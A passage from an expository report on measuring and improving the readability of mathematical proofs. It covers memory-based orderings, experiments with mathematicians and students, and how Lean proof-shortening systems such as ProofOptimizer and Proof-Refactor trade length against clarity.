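| Mean reduction in cumulative memory | 14% | 25% |
| Median reduction in cumulative memory | 8% | 24% |
| Proofs whose peak got worse | 0% | 2.5% |
| Proofs whose cumulative memory got worse | 0.5% | 4.3% |

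Many proofs had little room for improvement. The median proof in the library has 15 steps and a peak of 5, and over half of the proofs in the first column already had the lowest possible peak.

The starting order was also weak. Metamath's checker requires the facts in a particular sequence, which people didn't choose for readability, and a random order scored about as well. Proofs that a person has already arranged for readers would probably improve less.

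The measures also sometimes conflict. In one 15-step proof, the program lowered cumulative memory from 31 to 27 but raised the peak from 3 to 4. Lindsay and colleagues think a brief spike may be a minor drawback if there is less to remember overall. In a nine-step proof, both memory measures improved, but the average distance between a fact and its use rose from 2.6 to 2.7.

They state two caveats about treating the scores as a measure of mental effort. First, the number of facts on the board is only a proxy for memory load, because the game assumes that someone, such as a lecturer, has already decided how long each fact must stay there. A person reading alone doesn't know which facts will matter later. Second, if even the best order of a proof requires a great deal of memory, reordering may not make it noticeably more readable. They evaluated the new orders with structural measures, not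 with readers.

The game also covers only forward reasoning, in which facts come before their uses. Step 1 of the proof about increasing functions works backward by replacing the goal with a simpler one that has not yet been proved. Lindsay and colleagues suggest a richer pebbling game to handle such steps.

### Is a memory limit a model of the reader?

Peak and cumulative memory come closer to a model of the reader than a token count does, because people's working memory is limited. But neither measure includes a figure for how much a person can remember. Reducing a peak from 9 to 6 and reducing one from 3 to 2 both count as a cut of a third. If a reader can hold about four facts, the first proof is still above her limit and the second was already below it. A measure that rewarded bringing a proof below the limit would need a number from experiments on people, and that number might differ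 between readers.

A program that counts pebbles is not a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, because it does not predict how a reader will react. The safety argument for structural proxies therefore applies to memory measures almost as well as to length.

The choice of measure rests on a psychological assumption that could be wrong. `nnnn0` is the fact that every positive whole number is also non-negative. In the original order, it counts as a burden in the game for 47 steps, but hardly anyone has to make an effort to remember it. Lindsay and colleagues propose giving more weight to facts with more symbols or deeper nesting. This would still not require a model of the reader, but it would miss that `nnnn0` is easy because the reader already knew it. A weight for familiarity would require information about what particular readers know, so the program would then contain a model of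 them.

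## What do experiments with readers say about short, simple and structured proofs?

Experiments with readers give only weak support to the idea that short, simple or hierarchical proofs are easier to understand. Many of the experiments measured how readers judged the proofs, and only a few tested comprehension. Readers' ratings correlate more strongly with their confidence than with their test scores, so a structural measure that predicts ratings may still predict comprehension poorly.

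### Is a beautiful proof a simple one?

James McAllister wrote that mathematicians have customarily called a proof beautiful if it is brief and simple, and the mathematician Michael Atiyah considered elegance and simplicity more or less the same thing. If they are right, a token count should help predict which proofs mathematicians admire.

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested this idea. They asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. The participants then rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Inglis and Aberdein looked for groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together, a method that psychologists use to study personality. They concluded that ratings vary on four largely independent dimensions:

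- aesthetics (striking, ingenious, beautiful)
- intricacy (dense, difficult, not simple)
- utility (practical, informative)
- precision (careful, rigorous)

"Beautiful" and "simple" therefore belong to different dimensions. The table shows how closely the ratings for some adjectives matched those for "beautiful". A correlation of 1 means that the ratings for two adjectives put the proofs in the same order, and 0 means that the ratings for one did not tend to rise or fall with the ratings for the other.

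| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| explanatory | 0.20 |
| minimal | 0.12 |
| general | 0.12 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| difficult | 0.08 |

Simplicity was as weakly related to beauty as difficulty was. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that people link simplicity and beauty because simple proofs are easier to remember, so a mathematician who tries to think of a beautiful proof will tend to recall a simple one.

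Simplicity may matter more for explanation. Mathematicians were more likely to call a proof explanatory if they also found it useful, precise and not intricate. But each participant rated a different proof from memory, and nobody measured the proofs themselves. The ratings therefore show which descriptions mathematicians tend to apply together, but not which features of a text lead to them. A proof with few tokens also need not strike a reader as simple or minimal.

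Mathematicians notice when a proof is short, whether or not brevity helps them understand it. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, counted the adjectives that came directly before "proof" in posts on MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians answer each other's questions. "Simple proof" occurred 223 times and "short proof" 156 times, compared with 36 for "elegant proof" and 23 for "beautiful proof".

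### Do mathematicians agree about proofs?

If readers disagree about which proofs are good, no single measure can match all their judgements. Inglis and Aberdein tested how far readers agree by asking 112 mathematicians to rate the same proof.

The theorem says that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, then some line contains exactly two of them. The proof picks a line through at least two of the points, and a point not on that line, so that the distance between them is as small as possible. If the chosen line contained three of the points, two of them would lie on the same side of the spot nearest the chosen point. Those two would give another point and line that are even closer together, which is a contradiction.

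The proof comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of proofs that its editors consider close to perfect. The participants rated it on 20 adjectives, which gave a score from 4 to 20 on each of the four dimensions. Scores varied widely on all four. On aesthetics, 60.4% of the mathematicians rated the proof below the midpoint and 31.5% above it. One group of 51 found it beautiful, precise, useful and not intricate, while a group of 36 gave it low scores on every dimension. Neither research area nor career stage explained the differences.

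Another study found much more agreement. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare nine proofs of the proposition that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x = 1 or x = 4. Each participant saw 20 pairs and chose the proof in each pair that better explained why the proposition holds. The researchers told them not to think about how a particular audience might receive the proofs.

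The researchers turned the 760 choices into a score for each proof. Under their model, the probability that a mathematician prefers proof i to proof j is

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ),

where βᵢ and βⱼ are the scores of the two proofs. Only the differences between scores have a meaning.

| Proof | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prose that factorises the equation step by step | 1.52 |
| One line that states the factorisation | 1.23 |
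| Substitution of y + 1 for x | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive (if x is neither 1 nor 4, the equation fails) | 0.56 |
| The prose argument in two columns, with more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Picture of a cube changing into a box | −1.97 |
| Numerical approximation by computer | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, Mejía Ramos and colleagues repeatedly split the mathematicians into two random halves and calculated the scores for each half. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.947. The mathematicians came from Auckland and Rutgers, and the correlation between the two universities' scores was 0.909.

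The one-line proof came second, which favours brevity. Comparing the prose and two-column versions is more informative because they contain the same argument. Both rearrange the equation to x³ − 6x² + 9x − 4 = 0, split 9x into 5x and 4x, and factorise, but the two-column version gives much more detail. Based on the scores, a mathematician would prefer the prose version about 85% of the time.

Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail got in the way. Research on teaching has found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already know the subject, a pattern called the expertise-reversal effect. If so, a length measure would agree with these judges partly because they were experts. A student who has never factorised a cubic might prefer the two-column version. The comparison also changes both the layout and the amount of detail, so it doesn't isolate the effect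 of length.

Differences between the two studies help to explain why Mejía Ramos and colleagues found agreement and Inglis and Aberdein didn't. Inglis and Aberdein asked participants to rate a single proof, while Mejía Ramos and colleagues asked them to choose between two. People are generally better at comparing two things than at scoring one, and Mejía Ramos and colleagues consider this difference in method the main reason for the different results. Their participants also judged one quality directly, whereas Inglis and Aberdein combined ratings of adjectives into broad dimensions.

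The choice of proofs also raised the correlation, because a picture and a computer approximation are easy to rank below an ordinary algebraic proof. The topic was elementary, and Mejía Ramos and colleagues expect less agreement about complex or specialised proofs, where mathematicians differ more in what they know.

The 0.947 also measures the stability of group scores, and two groups' scores can match even when individuals disagree. If 70% of mathematicians preferred one proof to another, two large groups would produce similar scores even though nearly a third of each group disagreed with the majority. By contrast, Inglis and Aberdein looked at the spread of individual ratings. It is quite possible that mathematicians agree as a group about which of several easy proofs explains best, but disagree as individuals about how beautiful a particular proof is.

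Reputation also influences ratings. *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, by Inglis and Aberdein, found that pure mathematicians gave a proof higher aesthetic ratings if they learned that it had appeared in *Proofs from the Book*. Everyone read the same proof, so no structural measure could have predicted this difference.

### Feeling that one understands

The studies of mathematicians did not test whether participants understood the proofs. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, measured both ratings and understanding. They invited 454 second-year students on a pure mathematics course in Britain to read a proof by Georg Cantor, and analysed the responses of 146.

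Cantor's proof shows that no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. Given any list of these numbers, we can build a new number whose first decimal digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on. In the version the students read, each new digit is 5, or 3 if the digit it must differ from is 5. The new number differs from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete.

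The students rated the proof on the same 20 adjectives and then did three things:

- They said how well they had understood the proof, by choosing one of four options. More than half chose "vaguely understood".
- They answered 12 comprehension questions about definitions, steps and uses of the idea in other cases. The average score was 5.76.
- They summarised the proof in at most 40 words. Ten PhD students then compared pairs of summaries and picked the better one each time.

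| | Self-rated understanding | Test score | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic rating | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Self-rated understanding | | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Test score | | | 0.62 |

Students who felt they had understood the proof were somewhat more likely to find it striking or ingenious, but students who could demonstrate their understanding were not. When Kinnear and Inglis used all three measures of understanding together to predict ratings of intricacy, precision and utility, only the self-rating was significant. A student's view that a proof is simple may therefore reflect her confidence more than her understanding.

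Students' self-rated understanding correlated only moderately with their test scores (0.48), accounting for about 23% of the variation in them. The test was the best predictor of their overall course results, with a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for the self-rating. This is a reason to trust the test more, although the test is also an imperfect measure of understanding.

The study used only one proof, and just under a third of the students on the course took part. But in a later article, *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)* (2026), Inglis makes the wider point that a pleasing or impressive proof may create a sense of understanding whether or not the reader has understood it. A program trained to raise self-ratings, the kind of system that worries Kumar and Garrabrant, could therefore succeed by making proofs more impressive.

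### Testing a hierarchical proof

Comprehension tests check more directly whether hierarchy helps readers. Fuller and colleagues compared ordinary linear proofs with Leron's structured proofs. They recruited 300 mathematics students from 50 highly ranked US departments. Each student read one proof on a website, then answered questions without being able to look back.

One proof used calculus to show that 0 is the only solution of x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x. The other was Leron's example about primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. For each proof, about a third of the students read the linear version and the rest read a structured one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

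| Question | Calculus, linear | Calculus, structured | Primes, linear | Primes, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which summary is better? | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| How would the idea carry over to another problem? | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| How does the proof justify or use a claim? | 85 | 84 | 54 | 40 |
| How does the proof apply to a diagram or example? | 69 | 78 | 91 | 63 |

Students who read the structured versions were better at recognising a good summary, although the difference was statistically significant only for the calculus proof. This is the least surprising gain, because the top level of a structured proof is a summary. Students who read the linear version did better on most of the other questions, but usually by too little to rule out chance.

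The exception was the question about applying the prime proof to an example. Students had to say what the proof does if 3, 7, 11 and 19 are the only primes of the right kind. Of those who read the linear version, 91% answered correctly, compared with 63% for the structured one. Fuller and colleagues suggest that the linear proof works like a recipe once it has defined the key number M, while the structured proof spreads the same steps over several levels.

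If the researchers had only asked students how well they understood the proofs, the layout would have seemed to make no difference. For the prime proof, 52% of those who read the linear version said they understood it fully, compared with 52% and 48% of the two groups who read structured versions. For the calculus proof, the three figures were between 72% and 75%.

Fuller and colleagues also gave some of the students a description of structured proofs before they read one. Of those students, 33 viewed the format favourably and 21 unfavourably, compared with 20 and 37 among those who had no description. But they scored slightly lower than the other students on seven of the nine questions, although none of these differences in scores was statistically significant.

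In interviews with 18 other students, several liked the summary of the calculus proof, whose methods they had probably met before. Some who read the prime proof couldn't make sense of its summary until they had read the details below it. One student said he could follow the structured calculus proof only because he already knew where it was going. Fuller and colleagues therefore propose that a summary gives a useful framework to readers who know the technique but may confuse those who don't.

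Hierarchy is therefore hard to score from the text alone, because the same top level can help one reader and confuse another. The students also had almost no practice with the format, and they might do better after a course that used it or if a lecturer presented the proof.

### How readers connect the steps

In a study by Weber and Mejía-Ramos, which Fuller and colleagues cite, mathematicians reported that they understand a proof through its main ideas and methods. This suggests that they don't read proofs simply as lists of steps, but self-reports show how mathematicians think they read, which may differ from how they do.

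Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they decided whether short arguments were valid proofs, so the evidence doesn't depend on self-report. The undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, which suggests that they were working out the unstated reasons connecting those lines. This favours keeping a claim near the lines that use it, but the study covered checking a proof, which is only part of understanding it.

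Alcock also designed e-Proofs to show students such connections. An e-Proof presented a proof on a screen, highlighted the logical links between its parts and offered explanations of them. Roy, Alcock and Inglis tested one in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. According to Fuller and colleagues, students who used it did no better than students who read the same proof as ordinary text, and significantly worse than students who saw the proof in a lecture, both immediately and on a later test. Students had welcomed the e-Proofs, so this is another case where students' approval did not match their test scores.

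A more recent experiment with formal proofs had a better result. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) linked written proofs to Lean versions that a language model generated. The model had to follow the order of the written proof and use `have` steps, so that each written step corresponded to named claims in Lean. Readers see the written proof and don't need to read any Lean. They can choose a number and see every step worked out for it, using values that Lean calculated. They can also click on a claim to see which earlier steps it depends on, or choose a number that breaks an assumption and see where the proof fails.

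The participants were 16 computer science students, most of whom had taken a course on proofs. Each spent 15 minutes studying two related theorems with this tool, and another 15 minutes studying two others with a plain written proof and the Gemini chatbot. Half of the students used the tool first. All the students then answered questions without access to the proofs.

One theorem was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The proof multiplies the outer factors to get p = n² + 3n and the inner factors to get p + 2, so the expression is p(p + 2) + 1, which equals (p + 1)². One question was how to generalise the theorem. In a typical answer, a student from the chatbot group kept the added 1 fixed, whereas a student who had used the linked proof recognised that the added number depends on the spacing of the factors.

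| Measure | Linked proof | Written proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Steps put in their correct position | 59.0% | 63.9% |
| Self-rated success (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.3 |

The graders didn't know which tool the students had used. An instructor also compared the students' descriptions of the proofs and preferred those by students who used the linked version in 77.5% of comparisons for one set of theorems and 90% for the other. The difference in how well students put scrambled steps back in order was not significant.

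Self-ratings and test answers improved together in this experiment, so the two measures don't always diverge. The study also shows how a formal proof can help a reader who never sees its code. It doesn't show which part of the tool helped, but the students gave their highest usefulness ratings to the worked examples and to the slider that shows where the theorem holds. They rated the links between steps slightly lower. Since the e-Proofs also displayed logical links but produced no gain, the examples may explain much of the improvement. The sample was small, the proofs were short and algebraic, and Kambhamettu and colleagues had to revise their instructions several times to prepare one of the sets.

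### A verdict on length, named steps, hierarchy and generality

These experiments don't test whether shorter proofs are easier to understand. None of them compared readers' understanding of a long and a short version of the same argument with everything else equal. The ranking of the nine algebra proofs gives some support to the narrower claim that experts prefer proofs without routine detail, but it can't justify removing a step that a particular reader needs.

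Named steps are also untested on their own. Kambhamettu and colleagues used them to connect the written proof to Lean, but their readers also received worked examples. Pak and Schubert also studied readers, but they looked at the order of steps. A fair test would give one group a declarative Lean proof and another the same proof with its `have` steps merged, then ask both what each part is for.

There is some evidence that a hierarchical structure helps convey the outline of a proof, but none that it helps readers follow the justification of a claim or apply the idea to a new problem. For one of the two proofs, it made readers worse at working through an example. These studies tested Leron's format, not Lamport's.

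Generality is untested as well. The philosopher Mark Steiner rejected the idea that more general proofs explain better, citing a proof of Pythagoras's theorem that is more general than the standard one but, in his view, no more explanatory. Inglis and Aberdein found that "general" had little relation to any of their four dimensions. In an experiment by Malek and Movshovitz-Hadar, described by Fuller and colleagues, students who read a proof worked out for one example, in a way that carries over to all others, did better on unfamiliar theorems than students who read the general proof. Only three or four students read the worked version, so this is only a hint that specific cases help.

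## Does shortening a Lean proof make it more readable?

Shortening a Lean proof makes it more readable when it removes unnecessary steps, but less readable when it replaces a stated idea with a command that searches for the justification. Programs that shorten proofs do both, because both lower the token count.

### Golfing in Mathlib

Golfing is ordinary work in Mathlib. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a usual process in which people first get a proof to compile, then look for fragments worth turning into general lemmas, prove those lemmas, and rewrite the original proof to use them. Fu and colleagues consider golfing a legitimate but partial step in this process.

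The usual reasons for golfing concern the library more than any individual reader. Long proofs take Lean longer to check, which matters more in a library that many projects rely on. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathlib's weekly releases often rename declarations and break the projects that use them. A proof that cites fewer lemmas has fewer places to break. Golfing can also lead to more general results, because a good way to shorten several similar proofs is to prove one lemma that covers them all.

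Tidying also helps AI systems that write Lean. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) built a large library with a team of AI agents. One agent's job was to extract reusable proof strategies and retire failed attempts, which kept the other agents from getting stuck.

Style rules sometimes favour the longer text. The command `simp` rewrites a goal using every lemma marked for it in the library, and this set changes as the library grows. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) explains that Lean's reference manual therefore recommends restricting plain `simp` to steps that finish a goal. Elsewhere an author can write `simp only [mul_add]`, which uses only the lemmas in the brackets. This takes five tokens instead of one, but it is less likely to break and shows the reader which fact matters.

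Jeremy Tan has contributed lemmas to Mathlib and wrote his own library without language models. He calls a formal proof readable if a person can understand it at least as easily as the informal version, a definition that doesn't mention length. He also argues that readability encourages people to improve proofs. After contributors completed a large proof about Fourier series, they reduced a constant in the theorem from 2^(443a³) to 2^(44a³).

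Tan mainly criticises proofs by language models, which he calls "write-only" because their definitions are unnatural and their code is disorganised. Shortening individual proofs would fix neither problem. Fu and colleagues object more directly to length as a target, because this target can favour compressing a proof over stating a meaningful lemma.

### How ProofOptimizer shortens a proof

ProofOptimizer, Gu and colleagues' system from the first section, combines a linter that deletes useless commands, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and a loop that applies the model repeatedly.

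Its length measure is the token count from that section, applied to the proof without the theorem's statement. Gu and colleagues describe it as ignoring comments and line breaks, but the Python function in their appendix counts every blank line as one token, including the blank line left after it deletes a comment. Blank lines and comments therefore slightly increase the measured length, although both can help a reader.

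The linter uses a Lean check to flag commands that leave the proof's state unchanged. Deleting these commands is the safest way to shorten a proof because it removes only distractions for the reader.

Gu and colleagues trained the model in two ways. One was three rounds of expert iteration, the scheme from the first section in which the model learns from its own shortest valid rewrites. After the first round, the training data also paired each original proof with its latest rewrite, which gave the model examples of larger reductions.

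In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for each rewrite. If the original proof x has |x| tokens and the rewrite y has |y|, the reward is

(|x| − |y|) / |x|

if Lean accepts y and it is no longer than x, and zero otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at a time, and training favours those that beat the group's average. Suppose x has 200 tokens, one rewrite has 100, another has 160, and Lean rejects the other six. The rewards are 0.5, 0.2 and six zeros, with an average of about 0.09. Training then makes the 100-token rewrite much more likely and the 160-token rewrite slightly more likely. It makes no difference to the reward whether the missing 100 tokens were padding or the main idea.

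When the model had one attempt at each proof, reinforcement learning shortened the linted proofs in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, by 64% on average, compared with 49% for expert iteration alone. With 32 attempts, expert iteration did slightly better, at 72% compared with 71%, because reinforcement learning had made the model's attempts more alike.

Gu and colleagues therefore used the expert-iteration model for the final stage, iterative shortening. The model produces many rewrites of a proof, Lean checks them, and the shortest valid one becomes the input for the next round. The first six rounds used 64 attempts per proof, and the last two used 1,024. The table shows the average length, in tokens, of proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2, an automated prover. PutnamBench consists of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

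| Stage | miniF2F (194 proofs) | PutnamBench (75 proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 334 | 1,468 |
| After the linter | 302 | 1,359 |
| After 1 round | 144 | 1,123 |
| After 6 rounds | 104 | 969 |
| After 8 rounds | 75 | 811 |

The average length fell by 78% on miniF2F and 45% on PutnamBench. The average reduction per proof was larger, at 87.9% and 57.2%, because short proofs shrank by a greater proportion than long ones. Long proofs most need shortening, but they are harder for the model to shorten without introducing errors.

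Gu and colleagues also shortened Seed-Prover's proofs of four problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The longest fell from 36,478 tokens to 20,506, which is still far too long to read comfortably. They kept every lemma's statement (80 theorems in the longest proof) and shortened only the lemmas' proofs, so a reader who wants the outline has the same list of statements to read. The experiment took about 3,000 H100 GPU-hours per problem.

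### What shortening removes

An example from the appendix shows the change clearly. Given three equations in a, b and c, the task is to prove that abc = −56. This is the prover's version, which has 214 tokens if we count the blank lines:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_338 (a b c : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 3 * a + b + c = -3)
    (h₁ : a + 3 * b + c = 9)
    (h₂ : a + b + 3 * c = 19) : a * b * c = -56 := by
  have h₃ : b = a + 6 := by
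    have h₃₁ : -a + b = 6 := by
      have h₃₂ : (a + 3 * b + c) - (3 * a + b + c) = 9 - (-3) := by
        linarith
      linarith
    linarith

  have h₄ : c = a + 11 := by
    have h₄₁ : -a + c = 11 := by
      have h₄₂ : (a + b + 3 * c) - (3 * a + b + c) = 19 - (-3) := by
        linarith
      linarith
    linarith

  have h₅ : a = -4 := by
    have h₅₁ : 3 * a + b + c = -3 := h₀
    rw [h₃, h₄] at h₅₁
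    ring_nf at h₅₁ ⊢
    linarith

  have h₆ : b = 2 := by
    rw [h₃]
    rw [h₅]
    <;> norm_num

  have h₇ : c = 7 := by
    rw [h₄]
    rw [h₅]
    <;> norm_num

  have h₈ : a * b * c = -56 := by
    rw [h₅, h₆, h₇]
    <;> norm_num

  exact h₈
```

ProofOptimizer's version has 11 tokens after the same statement:

```lean
  have : a = -4 := by linarith
  subst_vars
  nlinarith
```

The command `linarith` proves facts that follow from linear equations and inequalities, and `nlinarith` also tries multiplying known facts together. In words, the short proof is: "a is −4 by linear arithmetic. Substitute this. The rest follows by arithmetic." It omits b = 2 and c = 7, the facts that make the answer obvious.

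The long version isn't good either. It spends three nested steps on subtracting two equations, and it restates an assumption as `h₅₁`. A person might add the three equations to get a + b + c = 5, then subtract this from each equation to get 2a = −8, 2b = 4 and 2c = 14. A Lean proof could state the three values, each justified by `linarith`, and multiply them:

```lean
  have ha : a = -4 := by linarith
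  have hb : b = 2 := by linarith
  have hc : c = 7 := by linarith
  rw [ha, hb, hc]
  norm_num
```

This proof has 37 tokens, and most readers would probably prefer it to the other two. A program that minimises tokens would choose the 11-token proof instead.

The loss is greater when a proof contains a real idea. One Putnam problem from 2015 defines a sequence by a₀ = 1, a₁ = 2 and aₙ = 4aₙ₋₁ − aₙ₋₂, and the Lean theorem says that the prime 181 divides a₂₀₁₅. The remainders on division by 181, with negative numbers for the larger ones, are

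1, 2, 7, 26, 97, 0, −97, −26, −7, −2, −1, −2, ...

Every ten steps, the sequence's remainders repeat with the opposite sign. The remainder of a₅ is 0, so the remainders of a₁₅, a₂₅ and so on up to a₂₀₁₅ are also 0. The first main claim in the original 324-token proof is that aₙ₊₁₀ has the same remainder as −aₙ for every n.

The shortened proof has 82 tokens and omits this claim. It proves by induction that 181 divides every term in positions 5, 15, 25 and so on, and leaves the arithmetic between one such term and the next to two automated commands, `simp_all` and `omega`. A reader can check that the induction has the right form, but the proof no longer shows why the pattern repeats. It also rewrites 2015 as 10 × 202 − 5 and then uses the case 10 × 201 + 5, which is puzzling.

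The original proof was cluttered too. Its induction step introduced six consequences of the main claim but needed only one. Deleting the other five would have helped any reader, but deleting the main claim improves the score just as much.

In other cases, shortening makes a proof more readable with almost no loss. In another Putnam problem, the task is to find a formula for a sequence T, and the answer is T(n) = n! + 2ⁿ. The prover's proof states this formula three times, with each claim nested inside the one before, and then closes each case with many overlapping commands. Shortening cuts the proof from 320 tokens to 34, leaving an induction with separate cases for 0, 1, 2 and n + 3, which is how a textbook would organise the argument.

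The largest reduction among the appendix's examples is from 1,097 tokens to 76. The theorem is that 22/7 − π equals the integral from 0 to 1 of x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²). In the original, the central step is to divide the polynomials, which turns the integrand into

x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²).

The polynomial part integrates to 22/7 and the last term to π. Most of the original proof justifies routine steps, such as splitting the integral in two. A good short version would keep the division and drop the rest, but a proof can have a low token count without doing this.

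Gu and colleagues found that a model trained on shortened proofs scored 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals. Brevity therefore helped a model learn to write Lean, but they did not test any of these proofs on readers.

### Short proofs that Lean checks slowly

Shortening often makes proofs faster to check, which is one reason for golfing them. On miniF2F, 114 of the 194 shortened proofs ran more than 10% faster than the originals, and 56 ran more than 50% faster. On PutnamBench, 50 of the 75 shortened proofs ran more than 10% faster, and 22 ran more than 50% faster.

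Some proofs became much slower when shortened. One theorem is that if m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, then m + n is at least 72. The original proof tried every value of m up to 71 and used a quick check to eliminate all but two before trying values of n. The shortened proof omitted the check and tried every pair, and the time rose from 4.9 to 74.6 seconds.

Neither version explains why the theorem is true. A person would write m = 8p and n = 8q, where p and q share no factor and pq = 14. Then p and q are 2 and 7 or 1 and 14, so the smallest possible sum is 8 × (2 + 7) = 72. Brute force needs few tokens because the computer checks the cases, so a proof can be short without helping the reader understand the theorem.

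Gu and colleagues then replaced length with heartbeats, Lean's measure of computing effort. The slow proofs disappeared, and 138 of the 194 miniF2F proofs now ran more than 10% faster. The average length was 96 tokens instead of 75. They suggest that combining the two measures could improve both speed, which is easy to confirm, and readability, which remains a guess.

### ImProver, LeanPolish and Lean Refactor

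Before ProofOptimizer, a 2024 system called ImProver, by Riyaz Ahuja, Jeremy Avigad and colleagues, prompted a general language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite proofs. It gave the model the proof state between commands, along with relevant retrieved material. According to Gu and colleagues, this approach can shorten human-written proofs but doesn't work well on the very long proofs that trained provers produce. When they gave similar proof-state information to a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, its results barely changed.

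LeanPolish (Bourigault, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its main program makes local edits without a language model. At each command that finishes a goal, it tries a fixed menu of 15 shorter alternatives. It also deletes unused claims, merges near-duplicate claims, and removes commands that Lean never reaches.

A filter blocks some edits that would be valid and shorter. The program normally won't replace a command in which the author named a lemma, gave an explicit value or split the proof into cases. It also won't replace a specialised procedure with a more general one. Bourigault describes the filter as a preference for proofs that are easy to maintain, but it also happens to protect information a reader would want. Some of that information may still be lost, because the program may replace a block of several steps with one automated command.

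When Bourigault applied the program to Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs of miniF2F problems, it removed 19.7% of the tokens, or 27.5% when she repeated it until nothing changed. It removed only 0.27% from a sample of 5,789 Mathlib files. One would expect such a small reduction if contributors had already shortened the library's proofs, though the filter also protects much of what people write.

About half of the accepted edits deleted unused or unreachable material. These deletions probably help readers most, though Pak warns that a step the checker doesn't need can still convey an idea. Bourigault explicitly does not claim that the results are more readable.

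Lean Refactor treats shortening as a problem with several goals. Lu and colleagues argue that length, checking time and compatibility with different Lean versions often conflict, and they find that a proof's length poorly predicts its checking time. Gu and colleagues report that length and heartbeats generally correlate, but their slow proofs show the same conflict.

To build the system, Lu and colleagues collected more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs, and a language model distilled them into 9,237 strategies. Each strategy records when it applies, how to carry it out and an example. It also carries two labels:

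- the median speed-up in the proof pairs that use it
- the versions of Lean in which all of its shortened proofs still compile

When a user submits a proof, the system retrieves strategies that suit it. A user who wants the shortest proof gets the closest matches. One who wants fast checking gets a list ranked by speed-up. One who needs a particular version of Lean gets only the strategies that work in that version. A general language model then plans and makes the changes, and Lean checks them.

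Lu and colleagues report shortening competition proofs by over 70% and proofs from research projects by over 20%. They also found that the shortened miniF2F proofs compiled in more later versions of Lean than the originals did, which is some direct evidence that shorter proofs are easier to maintain.

A strategy could in principle have a readability label too. The existing labels are easy to get because a compiler can supply them, whereas a readability label would need tests on people or some other proxy.

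### Designing lemmas instead of counting tokens

Fu and colleagues dropped length as the target. Their system, Proof-Refactor, runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and divides the work into four phases. Each phase receives only the Lean file from the previous one.

1. **Extraction.** A second language model suggests fragments of the proof that could stand alone. A special command turns each into a separate theorem, keeping only the variables that the fragment uses.
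2. **Helper design.** The agent groups similar fragments and searches Mathlib for related results. The second model then proposes more general lemmas to replace the fragments.
3. **Proving.** The agent proves the extracted theorems and the new lemmas, with the original fragments as a guide.
4. **Repair.** The agent rewrites the main proof to use the new lemmas and deletes the temporary theorems.

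One example is a 1968 Putnam problem about compact sets of rational numbers. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. The problem is to prove that for any list K₀, K₁, K₂, ... of compact sets of rational numbers, some other compact set of rational numbers lies inside none of them.

We build a compact set that no Kₙ contains. For each n, choose a rational number qₙ within 1/(n + 1) of 0 but outside Kₙ. Let S consist of 0 and all the qₙ. S is compact because the qₙ converge to 0, but it doesn't lie inside any Kₙ because qₙ is not in Kₙ.

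Most of the original proof's 86 lines show from first principles that S is compact. For comparison, Fu and colleagues ran Claude Code with an existing refactoring command. It moved that argument into a lemma about this particular S, and the result still had 84 lines.

Proof-Refactor produced two general lemmas. By the first, every nonempty open set of rational numbers contains a point outside any given compact set. By the second, a sequence converges to x if its nth term is always within 1/(n + 1) of x. With the second lemma, the proof that S is compact takes three lines, which apply the lemma to the qₙ, define S, and cite `isCompact_insert_range`, a Mathlib theorem that a convergent sequence together with its limit is compact. The whole file now has 52 lines. The proof uses each new lemma only once, so by Aryal's inequality naming them saves no length. The proof is shorter because it states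 the convergence of the qₙ as a separate fact, so the library theorem applies. A program that minimised length might also find the library theorem, but minimising length would give no reason to keep the lemmas as separate statements.

Fu and colleagues tested the system on AI-written proofs. Another language model scored each result from 1 to 5 on structure, quality of lemma statements, use of tactics, reuse and human readability.

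| | Claude Code, 12 Putnam 2025 problems | Proof-Refactor, 12 Putnam 2025 problems | Claude Code, 96 PutnamBench problems | Proof-Refactor, 96 PutnamBench problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Lemma statements | 3.76 | 4.28 | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Human readability | 3.99 | 4.26 | 3.67 | 4.18 |
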